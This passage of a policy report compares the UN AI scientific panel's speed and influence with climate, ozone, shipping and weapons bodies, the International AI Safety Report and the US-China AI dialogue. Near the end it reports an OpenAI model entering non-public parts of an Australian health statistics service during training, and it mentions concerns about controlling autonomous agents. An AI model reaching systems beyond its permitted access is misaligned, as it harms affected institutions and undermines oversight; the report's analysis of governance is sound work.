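The Advisory Body's most testable evidence about capabilities was its poll of May 2024, in which 74% of the experts expected technical change to accelerate. The poll's window for judging risks was 18 months, a period that METR's data cover well. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and METR later estimated the model's horizon at about five minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon had therefore grown 64-fold in 18 months, doubling every three months. The long-run trend of a doubling every seven months would have produced only a sixfold increase.

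Both estimates have wide error ranges, and combining their extremes gives growth of between 17-fold and 243-fold. Even 17-fold is well above the old trend, so the majority were right on this measure. But some of the growth was easy, because the climb from five minutes to 30 falls in the range where Fithian found little difference in difficulty.

The unquantified expectation of faster progress held up longer than the poll's ranking of risks or any benchmark score from that year. The ranking put unintended autonomous actions near the bottom, and the OpenAI incident began about six months after the 18-month window closed.

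The Advisory Body's findings on who has computing power have aged least. The Panel used a different list of clusters in 2026 and still found very little computing power outside the United States and China.

### Which findings last

Any estimate of how long a finding lasts is rough, because there are only two general UN reports to compare. But the Panel's findings fall into fairly clear groups, according to what would have to happen to make them untrue.

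| How long it is likely to last | Findings in the Preliminary Report | What would make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Top test scores; the length of task that agents can do; the share of developers' new code that AI writes (75%) | A developer releases a better model |
| About a year | National shares of computing power; the number of notable models from each country; investment in data centres | Companies build elsewhere or change their budgets |
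| Several years | AI serves few of the world's languages; most countries cannot inspect the systems they rely on; people lack reliable ways to oversee agents | Governments and developers train specialists, collect data and create new institutions |

Even findings that seem durable can go out of date suddenly. The Panel reported that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and a single breakthrough would make that false. No such breakthrough occurred between July and September, when the members returned to the subject in their brief and were no more reassured. A share of computing power, by contrast, can change only as fast as companies can build data centres.

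A finding can also seem to hold up just because nobody has checked it. One example is the Panel's 2024 figure of 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance.

### What a yearly report should contain

A yearly report best suits findings that last longer than test scores but change enough in twelve months to be worth collecting again, such as data on computing power, investment and national capacity. The most durable findings need less space, because governments do not need to read every year that AI serves few languages. The Panel should use that space to report whether anyone has recounted the old figures or made progress on the gaps.

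Leaving out capabilities altogether would be a mistake, since they create much of the urgency. The Panel could instead date each figure and state the test conditions, including whether the model had tools and how often it had to succeed. Readers could then adjust the figure with the growth formula, or at least see when to stop quoting it. The secretariat could keep a short online table of the fastest-changing figures and revise it every three months. This would take far less work than another thematic brief, because METR and Epoch AI already publish most of the numbers. Some members would still have to check that new scores were comparable with the old ones.

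The Panel could also publish a range for where it expects a figure to be when governments next meet, though individual forecasts are unreliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours (with an error range of 5.3 to 66), she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is close to her original prediction, so her January range has so far held up better than the doubts she expressed about it in March.

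A similar range for the Dialogue of May 2027 is easy to calculate. A horizon of 27 hours in November would grow in six months to about 49 hours if horizons double every seven months, or 86 hours if they double every 3.6 months. If the human timings were wrong by as much as ErnestScribbler considers possible, the range would widen to between roughly 20 and 200 hours. The Panel would have to state that the range applies only to software tasks that a computer can check, and that it assumes success half the time. Even so, delegates would learn from it that agents may be able to do a programmer's full working week by the time the Dialogue meets, which they could not learn from a score dated November.

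## What do older international institutions show about keeping up with science and technology?

A yearly scientific report is fast by international standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports. Governments have sometimes acted on science faster than that. Within little more than five years of signing a 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, they replaced a plan to halve their use of certain chemicals with a plan to end it, then brought the end date forward by four years. Both the IPCC and the ozone treaty could draw on excellent scientists, so the difference in speed probably has more to do with what governments had agreed to do with the findings.

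### The climate and biodiversity panels

Governments are the IPCC's members and take part at nearly every stage. They help decide what the scientists will examine, and they comment on drafts. Their delegates then go through each summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects. Oweke points out that the experts remain responsible for weighing the evidence and that the long cycle allows an extensive review. Governments also find it hard to disown a summary after approving every line.

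An argument over the timetable has held up the IPCC's current cycle, its seventh. The IPCC plans three reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Many countries want all three in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the second and third reports afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). At that meeting, in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree on dates, although the authors were already well into drafting.

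Governments have been arguing over the report dates since 2024 and are now at most ten months apart on any one report. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained in October. Under the fastest, the reports would come out in May, July and September 2028, and under the slowest, in May 2028, April 2029 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so under every option only the first report would be ready for it. The faster options would still get the other two to ministers before the summit.

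Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the slower timetable. The case for that timetable is that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing by June 2028 to suit a political deadline would give them less than three years, which is unusually short. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" that withheld science the envoy's country needed to save lives. Both concerns are reasonable, but after six deadlocked meetings the authors are no more certain how long they have.

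The governments resumed the meeting online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off talks on the reports' timeline until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so the delay may have settled the argument in favour of those who wanted a slower timeline. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

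The IPCC can also write special reports on narrower subjects, which take less time than a full cycle. The Paris climate conference asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015, and governments approved it 34 months later, in October 2018. Comparing this with the AI Panel's 62-day brief favors the Panel, because the brief covered a single event and came out unedited, but 34 months would clearly be too slow for AI.

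The biodiversity panel, formally the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), falls between the two. Oweke puts its assessments at about three years, even though governments also approve its summaries. Its first assessment, on pollinators, took just over two years, from December 2013 to February 2016. IPBES usually assesses one subject at a time, which probably explains much of the difference from the IPCC. An assessment with government approval therefore need not take six years, but in three years AI time horizons would still grow about 35-fold, even at the slower rate of doubling every seven months.

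### How governments tightened the limits on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They also destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited five of them, along with three related chemicals called halons. The limits applied to a quantity that each country could calculate:

consumption = production + imports − exports

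The amount of each chemical was weighted by how much it damages ozone. Each limit was a percentage of the country's consumption in 1986.

The negotiators expected these percentages to need revision, so they included a way to change them, called an adjustment. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printing of the original treaty, sets out the procedure:

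1. From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties (the states that have joined) review the limits. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics.
2. The panels report their conclusions within a year.
3. The secretariat sends any proposal for tighter limits to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
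4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that the states in it account for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

No parliament has to approve an adjustment, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined. The parties later changed the voting rule in the fourth step. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The change shifted some of the power to block a decision from large consumers to developing countries.

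The CFC limits show how quickly this could work. The table gives the cuts in consumption compared with 1986.

| Agreed at | Cuts in CFC consumption | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from July 1989; 20% from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 | 1 January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995; 85% from 1997; 100% from 2000 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994; 100% from 1996 | 22 September 1993 |

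HMSO's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) contains the London limits and a promise to review them in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the phase-out. The parties kept that promise, and the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) gives the resulting tighter schedule. The new schedule did not become binding until ten months after the meeting, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, a little over three months before the first new deadline.

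Delegates at the London meeting had good scientific reasons to act quickly. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the head of the World Meteorological Organization told them an assessment from 1988 and 1989 had confirmed that CFCs were causing the huge losses of ozone over Antarctica. The assessment had also found a measurable decline over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP, said committees of scientists, industry and governments all accepted that halving CFC output would not save the ozone layer.

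The 100% cut still had exceptions. Producers could make limited amounts for developing countries, and the parties could exempt essential uses. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, so the last permitted production for their basic needs ended only in 2010. Rich countries accepted this in exchange for wider membership, and it probably made the fast schedule for everyone else possible.

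Adjustments work only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* describes how the lawyers preparing for the London meeting therefore had to write two documents, an amendment for governments to ratify and a set of adjustments to adopt as a decision. The meeting adopted both, and the adjustments took effect after eight months and the amendment after 25, in August 1992. The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings since 1987, most recently in 2018.

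### Rules that take effect unless states object

Shipping and aviation agencies save time in a similar way, through a procedure called tacit acceptance. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, turned to it after problems updating the main treaty on safety at sea. Amendments to the 1960 version needed explicit acceptance from two thirds of the member states. Governments adopted six sets between 1966 and 1973, but too few states accepted them for any to come into force.

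The 1974 version made acceptance the default, so governments that don't respond no longer delay amendments. Once IMO members adopt an amendment to the technical rules, it counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless too many states object. Blocking it takes objections from more than a third of the member states, or from states that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. An accepted amendment takes effect six months later.

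Aviation rules can take effect faster still. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts a new standard by a two-thirds majority, and it can become effective three months later unless most member states register disapproval. But the technical work and consultation before adoption usually take about two years. Individual states can also opt out, which makes the system less strict than the ozone adjustments, which bind even parties that object.

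The Montreal Protocol also makes limited use of tacit acceptance. Under its original text, the parties had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, and any party that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from countries outside the treaty. The negotiators therefore used a binding vote for the limits but allowed opt-outs on a trade measure, which suggests that they did not consider one fast procedure suitable for everything.

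All of these shortcuts begin only after members adopt a measure, and the IMO's current climate talks have stalled before that point. In 2025 its members agreed on a "net-zero framework", which would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. Later that year a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal adoption, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Members approved a weaker text in London in December 2026. But they deferred adoption for the second time, and talks will continue in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

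Tacit acceptance would let the framework take effect about 16 months after adoption, but members have so far been unwilling to adopt it. The procedure may have made opponents fight harder against adoption, because they knew they would need a large bloc to stop the rules later. Some delegations now also argue that the IMO's air-pollution rules cannot include mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Governments seem to accept tacit procedures more readily for rules on lifeboats and fire doors than for anything that looks like a tax.

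### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, have moved much more slowly. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017. The convention's members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

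States held a five-day review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 changed during the week. At first a clear majority supported it, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and that night it became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

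At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without saying whether it would be legally binding. Because the next stage also requires consensus, any state will again be able to block an agreement.

Løvold favours a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to the United States and Russia. Ziegler (2026), writing on a teaching site on international law, found only a minimal agreement in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. There is a serious argument for requiring consensus. A treaty without the main military powers would not limit the weapons that matter most,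 and a state outvoted on its own defence would stay out. But the argument is weaker because the rule has not brought those powers into an agreement after twelve years.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty should look for another forum, which has worked before. When the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of states began separate talks in October 1996 and signed a treaty in December 1997. China, Russia and the United States did not join. Leaving a slow forum can save years, but the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

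### Where the time went

The cases lost time at different stages.

| Case | Gathering evidence | Approving text | Negotiating | Coming into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Most of a cycle of six to seven years | Governments approve summaries line by line | Six failed meetings on report dates | No rules to bring into force |
| Biodiversity panel | Most of about three years | Governments approve summaries | – | No rules to bring into force |
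| CFC limits, 1990 and 1992 | Up to a year for each panel | Governments do not approve panel reports | Two to three years between decisions | 8 to 10 months |
| Shipping climate rules | Not the main obstacle | Members weakened the text in 2026 | Adoption put off in 2025 and 2026 | About 16 months after adoption |
| Autonomous weapons | Not the main obstacle | Five days on a single mandate | Twelve years without a mandate for a treaty | Not reached |

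The climate and biodiversity panels could gain a lot from quicker drafting and review. In the shipping and weapons talks, faster science would probably have changed very little, because the states that objected opposed the rules themselves, or at least rules made in those forums. Even monthly reports from an AI panel would not overcome that kind of opposition.

The ozone treaty saved time by skipping ratification, and also by giving the experts' reports a scheduled use. The parties had to review the limits at least every four years and knew which numbers they could change, so they could use any finding that arrived before the review to decide whether to change them. The AI Panel reports to the Dialogue, which also meets on a schedule but has no limits to review, so a prompt finding may lead only to a discussion.

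### Did the assessments change policy?

The wording of the ozone adjustments doesn't show how much the parties relied on the assessments. Both the London and the Copenhagen texts begin with the parties deciding "on the basis of the assessments", or nearly the same words. But the Montreal Protocol allows adjustments on no other basis, so the parties would have had to write this even if they had barely looked at the reports.

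The expert panels' reports cannot have caused the political agreement to strengthen the treaty. Finland's environment minister, Bärlund, told the London meeting that governments had reached that agreement at their first meeting, in Helsinki, where the treaty also required them to set up the panels. Earlier science may well have contributed to the agreement, since other researchers had been linking CFCs to the Antarctic losses for some time. The panels more plausibly affected how far and how fast governments strengthened the treaty.

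Governments had other reasons to act by then. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, told delegates in London that shoppers were buying more ozone-friendly products and that manufacturers kept developing substitutes. Many rich countries reported that their national programmes were already ahead of the treaty's schedule. A tighter limit required little change from them and forced their competitors to catch up.

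Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology panels much of the credit for the later cuts. The panels brought in experts from the industries that used CFCs, who worked out together which uses they could give up and how soon. Governments would have found it hard to get this information otherwise, since a firm negotiating alone has reason to exaggerate the difficulty. This somewhat supports having company scientists on an assessment panel, although the CFC users were judging whether they could do without a product, while AI developers would be judging the risks of the product they sell.

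Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared a wider range of cases in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) and found that assessments varied greatly in influence. They had most effect when their audiences considered them relevant to a decision, scientifically credible and fair to different interests. Speed helps with relevance but can damage credibility and fairness, for instance if it leaves no time for outside review or for consulting countries with few experts. The AI Panel is already much faster than its predecessors, and more speed would not resolve its critics' complaints about undisclosed interests and methods.

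Oweke is more optimistic about the climate and biodiversity panels, which he thinks show that a good balance between science and politics can spur collective action. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe climate policy in a world without the IPCC. The present deadlock over publication dates is at least indirect evidence that governments think the reports matter. Countries would be unlikely to argue about the dates for six meetings if they expected the reports to have no influence on a stocktake.

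### How far the comparison with AI holds

CFCs had few producers, a point often raised by people who doubt that AI can follow the ozone example. According to the UNEP report, the ozone treaty's 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption in 1990. Frontier models have even fewer producers, nearly all of them in two countries, so on this point AI looks easier, but both countries would have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union were both parties to the ozone treaty during the Cold War, so rivalry alone need not prevent agreement, but neither saw CFCs as decisive for its military or economic position.

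The availability of substitutes is a bigger difference. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and a chemical company could make money selling the replacement. Some delegations in London said that deadlines pushed industry to look for alternatives, so governments did not need every substitute to be ready before they acted. A deadline might similarly push AI companies towards better safeguards, but it could not easily give them a substitute for capability, which their customers pay for and which also creates many of the risks.

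The ozone treaty also gave countries outside it reasons to join. China and India attended the London meeting as non-parties, and Tolba said that two newly industrialising nations outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. The parties set up a fund there to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. Richer members contributed according to the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget. The parties also banned imports of CFCs from non-parties. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The proposed UN fund for AI relies on voluntary contributions and involves no comparable bargain, because poorer countries are not giving up anything in return.

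Adjustments were simple partly because CFCs are easy to count. Governments could lower a limit from 50% to 25% without redefining what they were limiting. An AI agreement would need a quantity that inspectors could measure and that stayed closely tied to danger as the technology changed. Computing power used in training is fairly easy to measure, but a smaller model may catch up with a larger one as methods improve. The fast procedure would then have to revise the definition as well as the number. Ozone negotiators used slower amendments for changes closer to that kind.

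Comparing AI assessments with the IPCC's is misleading for a different reason. Most of what the IPCC concluded six years ago is still true, so its long cycle does less harm than a similar one would in AI. The IPCC's record is more useful as a warning about letting governments control the timetable. It also shows that a slow body can become very influential if its subject changes slowly enough.

All of these cases are hand-picked, and the ozone treaty usually appears in such comparisons because it succeeded. The less famous Rotterdam Convention is a useful check. It requires exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping listed hazardous chemicals. Its expert committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, and governments first considered the recommendation in 2006. Listing needs consensus, and a handful of states were still blocking it in 2025, almost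 two decades after the experts had finished their work.

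## Do smaller groups of countries assess AI faster?

Smaller groups of countries start sooner than the UN, but little evidence suggests that they work faster after that. The best test is the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of research on general-purpose AI that grew out of a summit of 28 countries and the European Union. It covers many of the Panel's subjects, and Bengio leads both.

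### From Bletchley to the second report

Britain hosted that summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there asked for a shared account of the science. Britain named Bengio as chair and provided the secretariat. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser to the latest edition. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The advisers can object to a passage but cannot block it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described the advisers' role as giving "technical feedback only".

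The 92 listed authors disagree about many things. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for doubting large claims about AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, is also listed.

| Publication | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
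| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 197 (from the Bletchley summit) |
| First report | 29 January 2025 | 257 |
| First key update, on capabilities | 15 October 2025 | 259 |
| Second key update, on safeguards | 25 November 2025 | 41 |
| Second report | 3 February 2026 | 70 |

The key updates were a later addition to the plan. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". By October 2025, developers had greatly improved their models by training them to reason step by step. Several had also added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Without the updates, governments would have waited until February for an account of these developments.

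The updates helped less than they could have because they came out so close to the second report. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about fivefold in the 259 days before the first update, but only 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold in the two intervals after it. Spacing the same publications evenly would have kept growth in each interval to a little over twofold.

The main reports have reached governments on time. The first came out 12 days before a summit in Paris, whereas the Panel gave delegations five days. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the second was timed for India's AI Impact Summit later that month. But good timing did not bring agreement in Paris, where Britain, which sponsored the report, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

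### Who backs it

A government that backs the Safety Report only nominates an adviser and allows its name to appear, and neither the writers nor the advisers endorse any policy. Even so, the United States declined to back the second report after supporting the first, while China kept its adviser. The number of countries on the advisory panel fell from 30 in November 2025 to 29 in February 2026.

The United States withheld support from the small group's report in the same month that it voted against the UN Panel's members. This weakens the idea that Washington objects only to the UN. American scientists still helped write the report, just as two Americans serve on the Panel, so the damage was mainly to the report's standing. American officials can now dismiss the findings more easily, and Chinese officials can ask why China should act on a report the United States will not support.

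### How the Safety Report compares with the Panel

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| From political promise to first publication | 6½ months | 21 months |
| Interval between publications | 41 to 259 days | 82 days (one case) |
| People | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 members with two co-chairs; 21 staff on the first report |
| Scope | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Seven themes, including economic effects, culture and governance |
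| Outside comment before publication | Government advisers, civil society and industry | No wide consultation before the first report |
| Right to test models or see developers' records | None | None |
| Role of governments | 29 nominate an adviser | All 193 may vote on the list of members |

A narrower scope can make a report faster to produce. A chapter on safeguards can draw on research its writers already know, while a review of AI's effects on culture or child safety needs different specialists and often starts with less evidence. If a report covers only one of these areas, its writers don't have to reconcile the two before publishing.

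The Safety Report has a clear advantage in outside review. *First key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), the Australian government's page on the October update, names four Australian contributors from civil society and industry, as well as the country's official adviser. If outside groups can contribute to a short update, the Panel should be able to consult some before it publishes a thematic brief.

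Neither body can see much of what happens inside the laboratories. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of governance experts in July, where participants complained that outsiders know little about how developers handle risk internally beyond what the companies choose to publish. The Safety Report's writers belong to a group that includes the developers' home governments, but they still have this problem and, like the Panel, synthesise existing evidence.

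The difference in standing is real but easy to exaggerate. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, so more than 150 UN members have no national on it either. Those countries still vote on the membership and have a chance to question the co-chairs in the Assembly. A country outside the Safety Report's group can read the report but has no formal way to ask why the writers left something out.

### Does the speed come from membership or method?

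The Safety Report took almost 15 months less than the Panel to go from promise to first publication. The UN lost that time before the Panel first met, not during the writing. The Panel published four months after its first meeting, whereas the Safety Report's interim edition took six and a half months from the summit, including the time needed to recruit its writers.

The evidence in the Safety Report is not much more recent on publication either. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before it came out. In those weeks, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio added a note about this under his own name. This shortcut is useful, but a single chair can take it more easily than 40 members who have agreed to review the whole text.

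The method of appointing experts seems to matter more than the number of countries involved. The Panel started slowly, and 193 states had to accept its rules, but the Advisory Body was also part of the UN and reported quickly. Guterres picked its members himself, and their interim report, written in eight weeks, came out five months before the Safety Report's. The comparison isn't exact, because the Advisory Body's report was on governance and needed less scientific review. One official, whether a British minister or a Secretary-General, can appoint experts faster than an assembly can, though an assembly's members gain some ownership of the result.

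Governments do not approve the text of either the Safety Report or the Panel's reports. A small group might also be slow if its members insisted on line-by-line approval, as the climate panel's members do, particularly if it included both the United States and China.

Most of the UN's extra delay therefore came from setting up the panel and should not recur every year. Part of it could return when the members' terms end in February 2029. If the Assembly waits until then to start choosing a new panel, and again takes more than five months, the UN will have no panel during a period in which time horizons could triple. Opening the call for candidates in the summer of 2028 would avoid this.

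### The proposal for two parallel reports

Some researchers expected that one body could not both work fast and include every country. In August 2024, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The group proposed that the UN produce a broad yearly report, with governments from every region closely involved, while a separate body led by independent scientists kept producing a narrower report on the most advanced systems. The two bodies would coordinate so that any conflicts between their reports were explained to governments.

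Two reports now exist, but the division of work between them is much less clear than the group proposed. The Panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control over advanced agents, the kind of subject the narrower report was supposed to cover. Participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised found that the two reports cover some of the same issues, including disruption to labour markets, biological risks and effects on personal autonomy. Coordination seems to depend largely on individuals, with Bengio leading both reports and Gill connected to both.

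Two reports are useful if one team catches what the other missed. But a warning that appears in both should not count as two independent findings, because the teams share a leader and read many of the same studies. The overlap also uses up scarce expert time that could go to subjects the Safety Report does not cover, such as whether governance instruments work. The Panel has admitted that evidence on these subjects is thin, and the original proposal would have had it spend more of its time on them.

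### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, so they can produce evidence that neither report can. An international network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its ten initial members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

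The network has run three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model that Meta had released in July 2024, and they had results ready for the launch. They wanted to see whether separate teams would get the same results, and found that small differences in test setup could change the score. The results of the second test appeared about seven months later, in June 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

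These exercises were slower than a laboratory's release schedule, and they mainly produced better methods. The second exercise needed translators and native speakers, because an automatic grader that works well in English may misjudge an answer in Telugu. This work is worthwhile, and the Panel could use it to support its own findings about language. But a government that wanted to know in June 2025 whether the newest frontier model was dangerous would not have found out from a joint test.

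The institutes have also moved away from safety as a general goal. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A narrower, more technical purpose probably makes it easier for governments with different politics to stay in the network. It also leaves nobody in the network responsible for telling other countries what the measurements mean for them.

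Individual governments, rather than groups of countries, still arrange access to the best models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American centre announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's agreement with one government does not give the other members of the network a right to the results. A single country with laboratories on its territory therefore has the best access.

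### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

A smaller group is not always faster, even when it has only two governments. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials did not hold the first round until September, as part of wider trade negotiations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

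The published commitments are short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely. Each side will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and help to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The most obvious difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" throughout, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to the new term. If the two governments use the terms differently, one could consider an accident with an ordinary model outside the arrangement while the other expects to be told about it.

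Neither version obliges a government to report a particular incident, answer questions about it or let anyone inspect a model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later went a little further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

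EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on guardrails, but BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and its report is best treated as unconfirmed.

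An earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, listed four requirements for a full arrangement: shared definitions, routine exchange of information, procedures for notifying each other, and consultation after an incident. The September deal promises some routine exchange of information and the beginnings of notification procedures. The lack of shared definitions is the most worrying part. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

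A channel could still be valuable before anyone has settled the definitions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, gives the example of a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. American officials would then need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understood the technology, and the existing hotlines were not designed for that. A phone call that prevented a military response would justify the channel, even if the two governments never exchanged test results.

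But the alert can go out only as quickly as the company involved discloses its part. OpenAI confirmed its part in the July intrusion five days after Hugging Face reported it, and until then American officials might have had nothing to tell Beijing. The channel is for warnings between two governments, so the Panel will learn from it only if one of them decides to publish.

### Who needs a seat?

Supporters of small groups point out that nearly all frontier models come from laboratories in the United States and China, so a rule that both countries accepted would cover those models whatever the other 191 UN members thought. The US government also prefers small groups. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government was committed to dialogue on the technology but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

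The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised similarly doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

The argument against small groups is that AI also affects countries outside them. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The White House announced its channel with China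 two days later. That channel would not have given Australia any warning, although Australia is among the best-connected countries outside the two AI powers, with an adviser on the Safety Report and membership in the network of institutes.

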